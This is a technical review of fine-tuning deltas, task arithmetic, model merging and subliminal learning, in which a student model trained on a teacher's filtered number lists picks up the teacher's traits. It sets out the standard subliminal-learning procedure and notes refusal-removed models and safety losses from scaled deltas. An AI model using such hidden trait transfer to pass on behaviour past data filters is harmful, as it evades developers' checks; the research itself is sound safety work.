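# What fine-tuning deltas encode: evidence from task vectors, model merging and transfer through unrelated outputs

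## What are fine-tuning deltas, model merging and subliminal learning?

A fine-tuning delta is the change that extra training makes to a neural network's weights. Developers train an existing language model further on narrower material, which changes its weights slightly. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives the delta. Since 2022, researchers have added deltas to models, subtracted them, scaled them and averaged them. Combining several models into one in this way is a form of model merging. Subliminal learning, discovered in 2025, is an effect in which a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's traits even when the outputs, such as lists of numbers, are unrelated to those traits. The effect appears most reliably when both models started from the same weights. This is also the condition under which adding deltas makes sense, which is why the two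 are studied together here.

### Weights, base models and deltas

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the strength of each connection between units a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Large language models have billions of weights. The first and most expensive stage of training, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and produces what the survey calls a base model. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images.

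In experiments on deltas and subliminal learning, the term "base model" is used a little more loosely. Many of them start from a model that its developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Here, "base model" means the starting point that several later models share.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the delta its definition:

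delta = fine-tuned weights − base weights

The subtraction runs number by number. If one connection had a strength of 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after it, the delta's entry for that connection is 0.03, and a model with seven billion weights has a delta with seven billion entries. To apply a delta, one adds it back with a scaling factor λ:

new weights = starting weights + λ × delta

When the delta is multiplied by λ and added to the original base, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 leaves the base unchanged. A value of 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two, which training did not produce directly, and a negative value moves the base away from the fine-tuned model. Adding, subtracting and scaling deltas in this way is called task arithmetic.

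The base plus its delta is the fine-tuned model, so anything that fine-tuning taught must be recoverable from the two together, whether it was a tone of voice or a memorised telephone number. This is true by definition, and we learn little from it about how the delta stores such things. Half the delta need not hold half of what the model learned, and it may not be possible to remove a single item and leave the rest. A delta also means little without its base, just as a list of corrections keyed to page and line numbers means little without the right edition of the book. Park and Cho (2026) state formally in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* that the usual operations on deltas are defined only when every delta comes from the same pre-trained weights.

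Ilharco and colleagues called the delta a "task vector", but the term has a second meaning. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for certain activations, which are numbers a model computes temporarily while processing a text, without changing its weights. When a model reads a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", its activations at the last arrow seem to summarise the task (give the opposite). Inserting them at the arrow of a new prompt, "big →", lets the model do the task without any examples. In this report, a task vector is always a difference between weights.

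### Model merging

*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), defines merging as building one network out of several by operating directly on their weights, with no new training data and little or no further optimisation. The simplest method is to average the weights. When the models share a base, this is the same as adding the average of their deltas to the base. Task arithmetic generalises this by giving each delta its own coefficient.

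Someone with a model fine-tuned to write code and another fine-tuned to speak Japanese can try to merge them into a model that writes code for Japanese speakers, without having either training set. Merging is also cheap enough for hobbyists, and Crisostomi estimates that it directly produced about 30% of the models on the Hugging Face Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models. The thesis contrasts this instant transfer with the slower method of training one model to reproduce another's behaviour from examples. Subliminal learning happens through this kind of training.

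### LoRA, rank and layers

Adjusting every weight of a large model demands a great deal of memory, so most of the experiments on subliminal learning use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The delta of W is (α/r) × BA, where α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. BA is the same size as W, so every weight can still change, but the changes cannot vary independently.

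Rank therefore limits an adapter's capacity. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning until they reached their capacity, then learned more slowly. Even rank 1 provides more capacity than it might suggest, with about 3 million trainable parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights.

The experimenter also chooses which matrices to adapt. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text. MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layers then transform the representation at each position separately. LoRA can be applied to either kind or both. In ordinary fine-tuning, Thinking Machines found that an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only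 adapter with 0.24 billion. Subliminal learning does not always follow this pattern. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got stronger transfer in several experiments when they confined LoRA to the attention layers. Rank and choice of layers are therefore worth noting in any experiment on subliminal learning.

### Distillation, by samples or by probabilities

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to give small models some of the abilities of large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which fine-tuned smaller models on the reasoning outputs of its large R1 model.

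What the student receives can differ a good deal. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a piece of a number. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then draws a token from those probabilities and moves on. In sampled-token training the student sees only the tokens that the teacher drew. Its penalty at each position is

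−log q(y)

where y is the teacher's token and q(y) is the probability that the student gave it. In logit distillation the student sees the teacher's probabilities themselves, and the penalty becomes

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

with p(v) the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) the student's, and the sum running over the vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher model continuing a list of numbers gives one token a probability of 40%, gives another 35%, and spreads the rest thinly. If the first token is sampled, the text shows only that it was chosen, while the probabilities also show how close the second came and how likely every other token was. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a simpler example in which a picture can be labelled as a dog, or as half likely to be a dog and half likely to be a fox. The notes also prove that the penalty computed from the teacher's full probabilities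 is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The amount by which the penalty exceeds that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The two methods have the same target. If the teacher draws tokens according to its own probabilities, the penalty on sampled tokens averages out, over enough samples, to the penalty on probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) use this identity in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, but point out that experiments depart from it because researchers train on a finite sample, filter the replies and sometimes alter how the teacher draws its tokens. Matching the probabilities directly avoids the noise of a finite sample at every position. Dubiński and colleagues compromise by matching only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Other papers call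 training on samples hard distillation and matching probabilities soft distillation.

### The standard subliminal-learning experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, and most later groups have reused their design with small changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and Hu and colleagues describe the original procedure as follows, with owls as the example.

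1. The researchers take a base model and give it a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, typically to continue a short list of random numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, so that no owl can slip through in words.
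4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the surviving requests and replies. This copy is the student, and it never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings, and compare how often it answers "owl" with how often the untouched base model does.

Nief and colleagues keep 10,000 examples per teacher and ask each student 50 questions, 100 times each. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) collect 100,000 examples and train with LoRA at rank 8 on the attention and MLP layers. Their students trained on a cat-loving teacher's examples named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's answers about animals, so a careful study includes a control student trained on numbers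 that the base model wrote without the special instruction.

Amjith and colleagues also tried a teacher instructed to hate cats. Its students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as the other students. But students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite. So for some traits, the student seems to pick up the topic but not the attitude, and "preference" may overstate what passes between the models.

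A teacher created with a system prompt has the same weights as the base model, so its delta is zero and contains nothing for a student to copy. Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect with fine-tuned teachers, which do have deltas. For a prompted teacher, one has to imagine a substitute, the change in weights that would make the base model behave as though the prompt were present. Hu and colleagues describe the prompted experiment as a special case of context distillation, a technique for training a prompt's effect into a model's weights, so the idea is not far-fetched. Still, comparing a student's delta directly with its teacher's requires a fine-tuned teacher.

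### Dispositions, skills and facts

A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way, such as favouring owls. A skill is an ability to carry out a procedure on new inputs. Dubiński and colleagues use the skill of counting how often the letter "e" occurs in a list of words the model has never seen. A fact is a particular association, such as the one between a person's name and their phone number.

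A preference for owls and a random phone number make very different demands on the training data. Any capable base model already represents owls and the concept of liking something, and a one-sentence prompt is enough to make it express a liking for owls. The data need only make the student more likely to do something it can already do. Choosing one trait out of the 35 that Amjith and colleagues tested takes about 5 bits of information. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, and general competence doesn't help the student guess it. If the number never appears in the data, the student can learn it only if the data encode it in some other form.

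Skills fall somewhere in between, and exactly where varies by skill. In the letter-counting experiment, the base model already got 27.3% of the answers right, so a student had some ability to build on. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a far more arbitrary skill, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with 420 randomly chosen parameters. The base model had no relevant knowledge for this task, and the teacher needed 50,000 worked examples to become good at it. The task is arbitrary, like a fact, but its rule also applies to inputs outside the training set, as a skill does.

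### The partial-copy hypothesis

Merging moves a delta from one model to another openly, by adding numbers. The partial-copy hypothesis holds that subliminal learning does something similar by way of data: training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights part of the way along the teacher's delta, and the trait comes with the movement. In symbols,

student's delta = c × teacher's delta + remainder

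where c is a number between 0 and 1, and the remainder is whatever the student learned that has no component in the teacher's direction, such as habits peculiar to writing lists of numbers. The copy would be implicit, since nobody hands the student any weights, and it would be lossy, since c may be small and the remainder large. Apart from that remainder, the student would amount to a merged model with the teacher's delta scaled down to a fraction c.

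Theory gives a reason to expect the student to move somewhat towards the teacher when the two models share a base. A positive c would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, which also claims that this component carries the trait. If it does, removing the component from the student should remove the trait, and the remainder on its own should have little effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the student mainly learns a single steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. A student could learn such a vector through weight changes that look nothing like the teacher's.

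During transfer, do the student's weights move along the teacher's delta, or do they only change in a way that produces similar behaviour? If they do move along the delta, would the student also acquire the other facts and skills the delta holds, including those unrelated to the outputs it was trained on?

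## What do adding, subtracting and averaging deltas show?

Adding a model's full delta to its own base restores the fine-tuned model by definition, so it shows nothing about how the delta is organised. Tests that use the delta in ways it wasn't trained for are more informative. Researchers can halve it, negate it, add it to other deltas, or combine three deltas to stand in for a fourth that nobody trained. They can also add it to another model that was trained from the same base on something else. These operations produce weights that no training run reached, and nothing guarantees that the resulting model will work.

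### Negation, addition and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues ran most of these tests first. To test negation, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on eight separate tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite images, then subtracted each delta from the base model. In the largest version of CLIP they tried, this cut average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition benchmark, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. As a control, they used a random vector with the same magnitude in every layer. This lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the targeted loss came from the delta's direction rather than its size.

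They did the same with toxic text. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on online comments rated as highly toxic raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the delta from the base model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.4 to 16.9). Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%. Training the model to make toxic comments less likely reduced the share to zero but left the model unable to predict ordinary text, with a perplexity above ten billion.

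The base model had never seen the toxic fine-tuning data, so subtracting the delta reduced a tendency the model already had. Fine-tuning must have strengthened that tendency by moving the weights in a direction whose reverse weakens it. One would expect this of a disposition more than of a newly memorised phone number, which has no obvious opposite.

For addition, Ilharco and colleagues summed the CLIP deltas and compared the result with the separate specialists, choosing the scaling factor on held-out data. A model with two deltas kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight it kept 91.2%, so one set of weights can hold eight sets of changes with a moderate loss of accuracy. Adding deltas from other people's models helped much less. The team fine-tuned the language model T5 on four text-classification tasks, then searched 427 compatible models on Hugging Face for a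 delta that would improve results on each task. This raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

The analogy test asks more of a delta, because it requires its parts to be separable. Suppose we want a model that can tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, but only have labels for Amazon reviews. The missing delta can be estimated as

sentiment on Yelp ≈ sentiment on Amazon + (Yelp text − Amazon text)

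where the last two deltas come from training on unlabelled reviews. This can work only if the Amazon sentiment delta is roughly a sum of something about sentiment and something about Amazon. With Amazon as the target and the mid-sized T5, the estimate reached 92.7% accuracy. A model trained only on Yelp labels reached 90.8%, and one trained on real Amazon labels reached 93.2%. For the largest T5 with Yelp as the target, the gain was just 0.1 points, though there was little left to gain. In a similar test with photographs and sketches, analogies improved CLIP by 3.4 points, about as much as collecting a hundred labelled images. The effect is real but small, and it needed a separate, larger coefficient for the sentiment delta.

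### Grafting a delta onto another model

In *Chat Vector* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues tested whether a delta would still work after the base model had been trained further. Meta had released Llama 2 as a pre-trained model and as a chat model trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Subtracting the pre-trained model's weights from the chat model's gives the "chat vector". Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight pre-trained model further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, which taught it the language but not how to answer questions, and then added the chat vector.

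They had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 translated questions on a ten-point scale. The grafted model scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 for the same Chinese model fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and replies. With another group's Chinese Llama, ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.58 and the graft 7.07. For both Chinese models, combining fine-tuning with the graft gave the highest score. A Korean Llama with the chat vector scored 6.08, while a fine-tuned Korean version scored 4.15. No human raters checked any of these grades.

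Adding the chat vector transferred an unwanted habit of answering in English along with the ability to answer at all. In the second Chinese model, only 20.9% of replies to a set of safety questions were in Chinese, and Huang and colleagues found that the rest were largely in English. This matters for subliminal learning because copying part of a teacher's delta might also transfer unwanted habits.

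Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, swapped the instruction-tuning deltas of two successive Llama versions. In the table, GSM8K tests school arithmetic, MATH tests competition problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. All scores are percentages.

| Model (8 billion weights) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | IFEval |
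|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 delta | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 delta | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The MATH column shows the clearest effect. Both bases score below 20%. With the 3.0 delta, the newer base scores 29.9%, almost the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct. With the 3.1 delta, the older base scores 44.7%, most of the way to Llama 3.1 Instruct's score. The score depends much more on the delta than on the base, which is good evidence that the delta contains whatever makes the two Instruct models differ at mathematics. But the two bases perform almost identically on these tests, so the swap provides little evidence about how well a delta works on a less similar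 base.

Two groups tried to transfer reasoning between models in 2025. In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem took two versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the same arithmetic problems. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good attempts at the problems. They subtracted the SFT model's weights from the RL model's, hoping to cancel what the two had in common and keep the reasoning, and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct.

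Adding the vector raised GSM8K scores by 2.6 points for the 1.5-billion-weight model and 3.6 points for the 7-billion-weight model. The larger gains in the paper's abstract combine the vector with an instruction to "think step by step", which the unmodified model did not receive. Subtracting the vector from the smaller model lowered its score by 11.8 points, but lowering a model's score is easier than raising it. Each figure comes from a single run. On BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 6.7% to 16.9%, while the larger model's rose only from 27.3% to 28.2%.

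*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) questions the subtraction itself. If both of the Qwen models started from a common base, then

reasoning vector = RL delta − SFT delta

and adding it to a third model also subtracts whatever SFT taught. The subtraction isolates reasoning only if the two deltas share a large component that cancels. In the experiments behind *Knowledge is Not Enough*, SFT and RL deltas were nearly orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so there was almost nothing in common to cancel. It proposes measuring the RL change from the SFT model instead, so that the vector contains only what RL added.

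Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, used the simpler kind of delta. They subtracted a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from s1-32B, a version fine-tuned on written-out chains of reasoning, and added the result to a Japanese descendant of Qwen. The Japanese model's score on 30 competition problems then rose from 4 to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English. The test was small, with only 30 problems and one run, and the grading counted any response that contained the correct number anywhere. Reasoning models tend to write long responses, which gives them more chances to include that number.

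### Using only part of a delta

Under the partial-copy hypothesis, a student ends up with some fraction of its teacher's delta, so it matters how adding only part of a delta changes a model. The results vary between experiments. In Oguchi and colleagues' experiment, the effect grew fairly steadily, from 6 correct answers in Japanese with a quarter of the vector to 7 with half and 10 with either three-quarters or all of it. Zbeeb and colleagues got 47.2% on GSM8K with half of their vector, 50.0% with all of it and 48.1% with one and a half times as much.

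Huang and colleagues found that halving the chat vector almost stopped the second Chinese model from replying in English, with 99.9% of its replies to the safety questions now in Chinese. But the quality score dropped from 7.07 to 4.61, and the share of unsafe replies to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When they instead added half the vector to a version of the same model that had already had instruction training in Chinese, it scored 7.89, compared with 7.86 for the full vector, and its replies were at least about as safe.

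So half a delta does not give a uniformly fainter version of the fine-tuned model. Different behaviours in the same delta fade at different rates, and the rate depends on what the receiving model can already do. A student with a small share of its teacher's delta might show one of the teacher's traits clearly and another hardly at all. Measuring one trait is then a poor way to estimate how much of the delta came across. (Scaling shrinks every entry of a delta equally, whereas pruning deletes some entries and keeps others, which is a different test.)

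Stopping fine-tuning early also gives a partial delta. Ilharco and colleagues found that a delta quickly turns towards its final direction. When they added unfinished deltas from two image tasks, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred training steps, so brief training is enough to find the useful direction, at least in CLIP.

### Merging many models at once

In most of these experiments, researchers chose deltas that they expected to combine well. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged random subsets of fine-tuned models. They took four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each. These included models for medicine, finance, home automation and Italian, and some whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse requests. They merged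 the subsets using six methods and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks.

Plain task arithmetic was the only method that reliably produced a useful gain. Merging all twelve versions raised average accuracy over the base by 1.02 points, and every merge of six or more beat its base. Individually, only a quarter of the downloaded versions beat their base, and on average they scored 1.11 points lower. For three of the four bases, merges of four or more usually or always beat the best single version. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of that size matched the best version, which was unusually strong.

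A dozen mostly harmful deltas can combine into a helpful one because the software that Hitit and colleagues used divides their sum by the number of models, which makes their task arithmetic an average. The deltas were also close to orthogonal. The average of n orthogonal deltas of equal length is 1/√n as long as each of them, or 29% for twelve models, and it contains each delta at one-twelfth of its strength. Averaging therefore nearly removes changes peculiar to one model while keeping those that several models share. Accuracy hardly changed when the team multiplied the average by anything from 0.1 to 1.9, but without the division it fell quickly as the multiplier rose.

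More elaborate methods try to prevent this cancellation, which did harm here. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each delta and resolves sign conflicts by a vote. It gained 0.13 points with twelve models, while Iso-C, which gives every direction in the merged delta equal weight, lost 5.36. When Hitit and colleagues instead merged three mathematics models with three medical ones, the combined model did about as well on each subject as a merge of that subject's specialists alone. Merging works better with models trained for distinct tasks than with a random set whose tasks overlap.

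The benefit of each extra model follows a regular pattern. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists in areas of mathematics, science and programming from Qwen2.5 bases of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They evaluated 10,866 merged models and fitted this formula to the average loss, the penalty for assigning low probability to the correct next token:

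expected loss = L* + B/N^β + (A/N^γ)/(k + b)

N is the number of weights in the base and k is the number of specialists in the merge. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms form a floor that adding specialists can't lower, though a larger base can. The last term is a tail that shrinks as specialists are added. If b is close to zero, merging two specialists instead of one halves the tail, and merging five cuts it by 80%. Wang and colleagues saw most of the improvement by the fifth or sixth specialist. The formula fitted all four merging methods they tried, with R² above 0.98.

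The 1/k comes from averaging. Suppose the specialists' deltas have mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how they scatter around the mean. The average of k randomly chosen deltas has the same mean, but its covariance is only Σ/k. Near the base, the loss is approximately a quadratic function of the change in weights, with slope g and curvature H. Adding c times the average delta then gives an expected loss of

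base loss + c·gᵀμ + ½c²·μᵀHμ + ½c²·Tr(HΣ)/k

The terms before the last one make up the floor, which depends only on the mean delta. The last term is the loss added by differences among the specialists' deltas, which count most in directions where the loss is sensitive. As more specialists are added, the merged model approaches the base plus c times their mean delta. A low loss in a large merge therefore shows that the average change was useful, but not that every specialist's abilities are intact.

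### Interference and weight disentanglement

Researchers call it interference when adding one delta damages the effect of another. Ilharco and colleagues found that deltas for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, and suggested that this was why they could be added with little interference. The deltas that overlapped most came from related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

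But orthogonal deltas can still interfere, because a network's output depends on products of its weights. Take a toy network that computes w₁ × w₂ × x, with both weights equal to 1. One delta raises w₁ to 2 and another raises w₂ to 2. They change different weights, so they are exactly orthogonal. Either delta alone increases the output from x to 2x. Together they increase it to 4x, rather than the 3x they would give if their effects added up.

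What addition really needs is a property of the network's behaviour. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard described it in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) and called it weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the deltas for two tasks with different inputs. For any scaling factors α₁ and α₂ in the range of interest, the network with weights θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ should give

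- f(x; θ₀ + α₁Δ₁) when x belongs to the first task,
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂Δ₂) when x belongs to the second,
- f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to neither.

Each delta should change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that pre-training gives CLIP models much of this property, and that linearised fine-tuning, which removes cross-terms like the one in the toy network, increases it. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, adding deltas works when the tasks are unrelated or aligned, and subtracting one works when they are unrelated or opposed.

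Perfect disentanglement would make subliminal learning from a fine-tuned teacher impossible. If a delta for loving owls affected only questions about animals, the teacher would write lists of numbers exactly as the base model does, and a student trained on them could not pick up the love of owls. The student can learn the trait only because the delta also changes unrelated outputs, which is a defect when merging models.

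To do all its tasks well, a merged model seems to need weight changes that no combination of the deltas contains. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues merged nine image-classification models, then briefly trained the merged model on a few labelled examples from all nine tasks. Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. Nearly all of the change in weights lay outside the space of possible combinations of the deltas, and the part inside it contributed less than a tenth of a point. The labelled examples supplied new information, but training the weights beat tuning the coefficients that combine the deltas, even with one example per class.

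### What stays behind in the base

Another objection is that the delta leaves out some of what a task needs. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACT* that fine-tuning barely changes certain weights because they already suit the task. These weights contribute almost nothing to the delta, but the fine-tuned model depends on them.

To find them in CLIP, they looked for weights that barely moved during fine-tuning, strongly affected the task's loss, and received unusually large changes from some other task. Fewer than 2% of the weights qualified. Resetting these weights to their pre-trained values moved accuracy on a car-recognition task from 86.49% to 86.61%, so the delta's entries there were unnecessary. When they instead disturbed the same weights with another task's delta, magnified thirty times, accuracy fell to 5.04%. An equally magnified disturbance to randomly selected weights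 left accuracy at 70.64%.

The effect is far smaller in real merges, which don't use thirty times the normal strength. When Shi and colleagues merged pairs of models and restored only the critical weights to their base values, accuracy on the affected task recovered by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the pairs they highlight. In another experiment, they removed some of the base's strongest directions, and accuracy on several tasks collapsed. The random directions they removed for comparison all came from outside the strongest ones, so the contrast mainly shows that the model needs the base's main structure. The merging method they built to protect the strongest directions usually helps. With the largest CLIP model and eight tasks, it raised accuracy from 84.9% under plain task arithmetic to 92.8%, but with the smallest model and twenty tasks, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 59.9%.

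The main experiments all use image models, and "task-specific knowledge" is too strong a name for weights that fine-tuning left unchanged. Still, the basic point is sound. A delta records what training changed, and training doesn't need to change what already works. The more of a task the base model can already do, the less of the finished ability will appear in the delta.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows the same dependence in a language model. They fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the delta from one checkpoint to another. The fourth checkpoint's delta raised the final checkpoint's score on GSM8K from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning that checkpoint directly. Added to the third checkpoint, the same delta lowered the score from 24.4% to 22.6%, although direct fine-tuning raised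 it to 60.4%. The first checkpoint's delta lowered the final checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%.

The fourth delta is better described as a set of changes that produce skill at arithmetic in a network already close to the one they were made for. If it had been a self-contained skill, it should have helped the third checkpoint too. Merging supports this description of deltas in general. Their directions are meaningful, and one can often reverse or combine them, but they encode changes relative to a particular base.

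This is somewhat encouraging for the partial-copy hypothesis. A student that starts from its teacher's base already has all the weights the teacher's delta relies on, so even a partial copy could have an effect. But model merging starts with the exact delta, while a student has only the teacher's outputs. Apart from work on merging adapters that store facts, these experiments also mostly tested dispositions and skills, so success in transferring chat or arithmetic ability by adding deltas doesn't guarantee that a phone number would transfer too.

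## Do deltas hold facts as well as skills?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, so a delta can hold them. It is less clear how many it can hold, or whether averaging the delta with another one erases them.

Facts are harder to merge than skills, and harder to test. A few dozen sums show roughly how well a model adds, but each number in a phone book has to be learned and tested separately, and a single incorrect digit makes the number wrong. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" also often can't give A when asked about B, so Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, added training questions that describe a person or thing and ask for its name.

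Average scores can hide a lot of change among such items. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models further on newer web pages and compared their answers to news questions one by one. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.3 points of accuracy on true-or-false questions about events from before its original cutoff, but 8.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably guesses. Even so, a steady average doesn't mean that the model's knowledge of every fact stayed the same.

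### Phone numbers in an adapter

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how many arbitrary facts a LoRA adapter can learn. Its PhoneBook dataset pairs questions about made-up people ("What is the phone number of Jane Doe?") with made-up numbers, and an answer counts only if it matches the number exactly. The paper also uses CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", which requires the adapter to override facts the base model already gets right.

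The experiments used adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with ranks from 2 to 1,024, trained on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts. The adapters learned both kinds. At any given rank, performance held up until the number of tokens passed a threshold, then fell sharply. Higher-rank adapters had a higher threshold, but doubling the rank did not double it. The number of tokens stored per trainable weight peaked at low ranks, typically around rank 4.

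On Llama, adapters confined to the MLP layers always memorised more than adapters confined to the attention layers, and adapters in the first 16 layers generally did better than those in the last 16.

### Measuring capacity in bits

Tokens are an awkward unit for measuring capacity, because some are much easier to predict than others. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity in bits by training adapters on random text. Each training sequence consists of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so neither grammar nor the other sequences help to predict it. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

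After training, they add up −log₂ p over the 64 tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The total is the number of bits one would still need to write the sequence down with the model's help, so

memorised bits = 704 − bits still needed

or zero if the result is negative. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% needs 2 bits per token, or 128 for the sequence, and has therefore memorised 576. Tan and colleagues sum this over all the training sequences and repeat the measurement with larger training sets. The largest total they find is the adapter's capacity. Random sequences that were not in the training data scored less than 0.25 bits each, so the method measures memory and little else.

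They made their most thorough measurements on a small model with 2.2 million weights, training for 256,000 steps.

| Trained part | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
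| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

With nearly the same number of trainable weights, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ratio was more than four, although attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate and better settings might narrow the gap. These findings agree with the phone-book results. In several subliminal-learning experiments, however, Dubiński and colleagues found stronger transfer with adapters confined to attention. If both patterns hold up, the layers that pass on traits most readily are poor places to store arbitrary facts.

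The estimates for real language models come from rank-1 adapters. The one for Qwen2.5-0.5B had 550,000 trainable weights. Given 3,200 sequences, it memorised 54% of their bits within 16,000 steps:

3,200 × 704 × 0.54 ≈ 1.2 million bits

which is about 2.2 bits per trainable weight. The figure for the 1.5-billion-weight model was 2.0, and both were still rising when the comparison ended. From this Tan and colleagues extrapolate to a typical adapter. At rank 16, an adapter on all layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million trainable weights, and at 2 bits each it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. At 33 bits per ten-digit phone number, that would be room for some 2.4 million numbers. They measured nothing larger than 1.5 billion weights, so this is an order of magnitude and no more.

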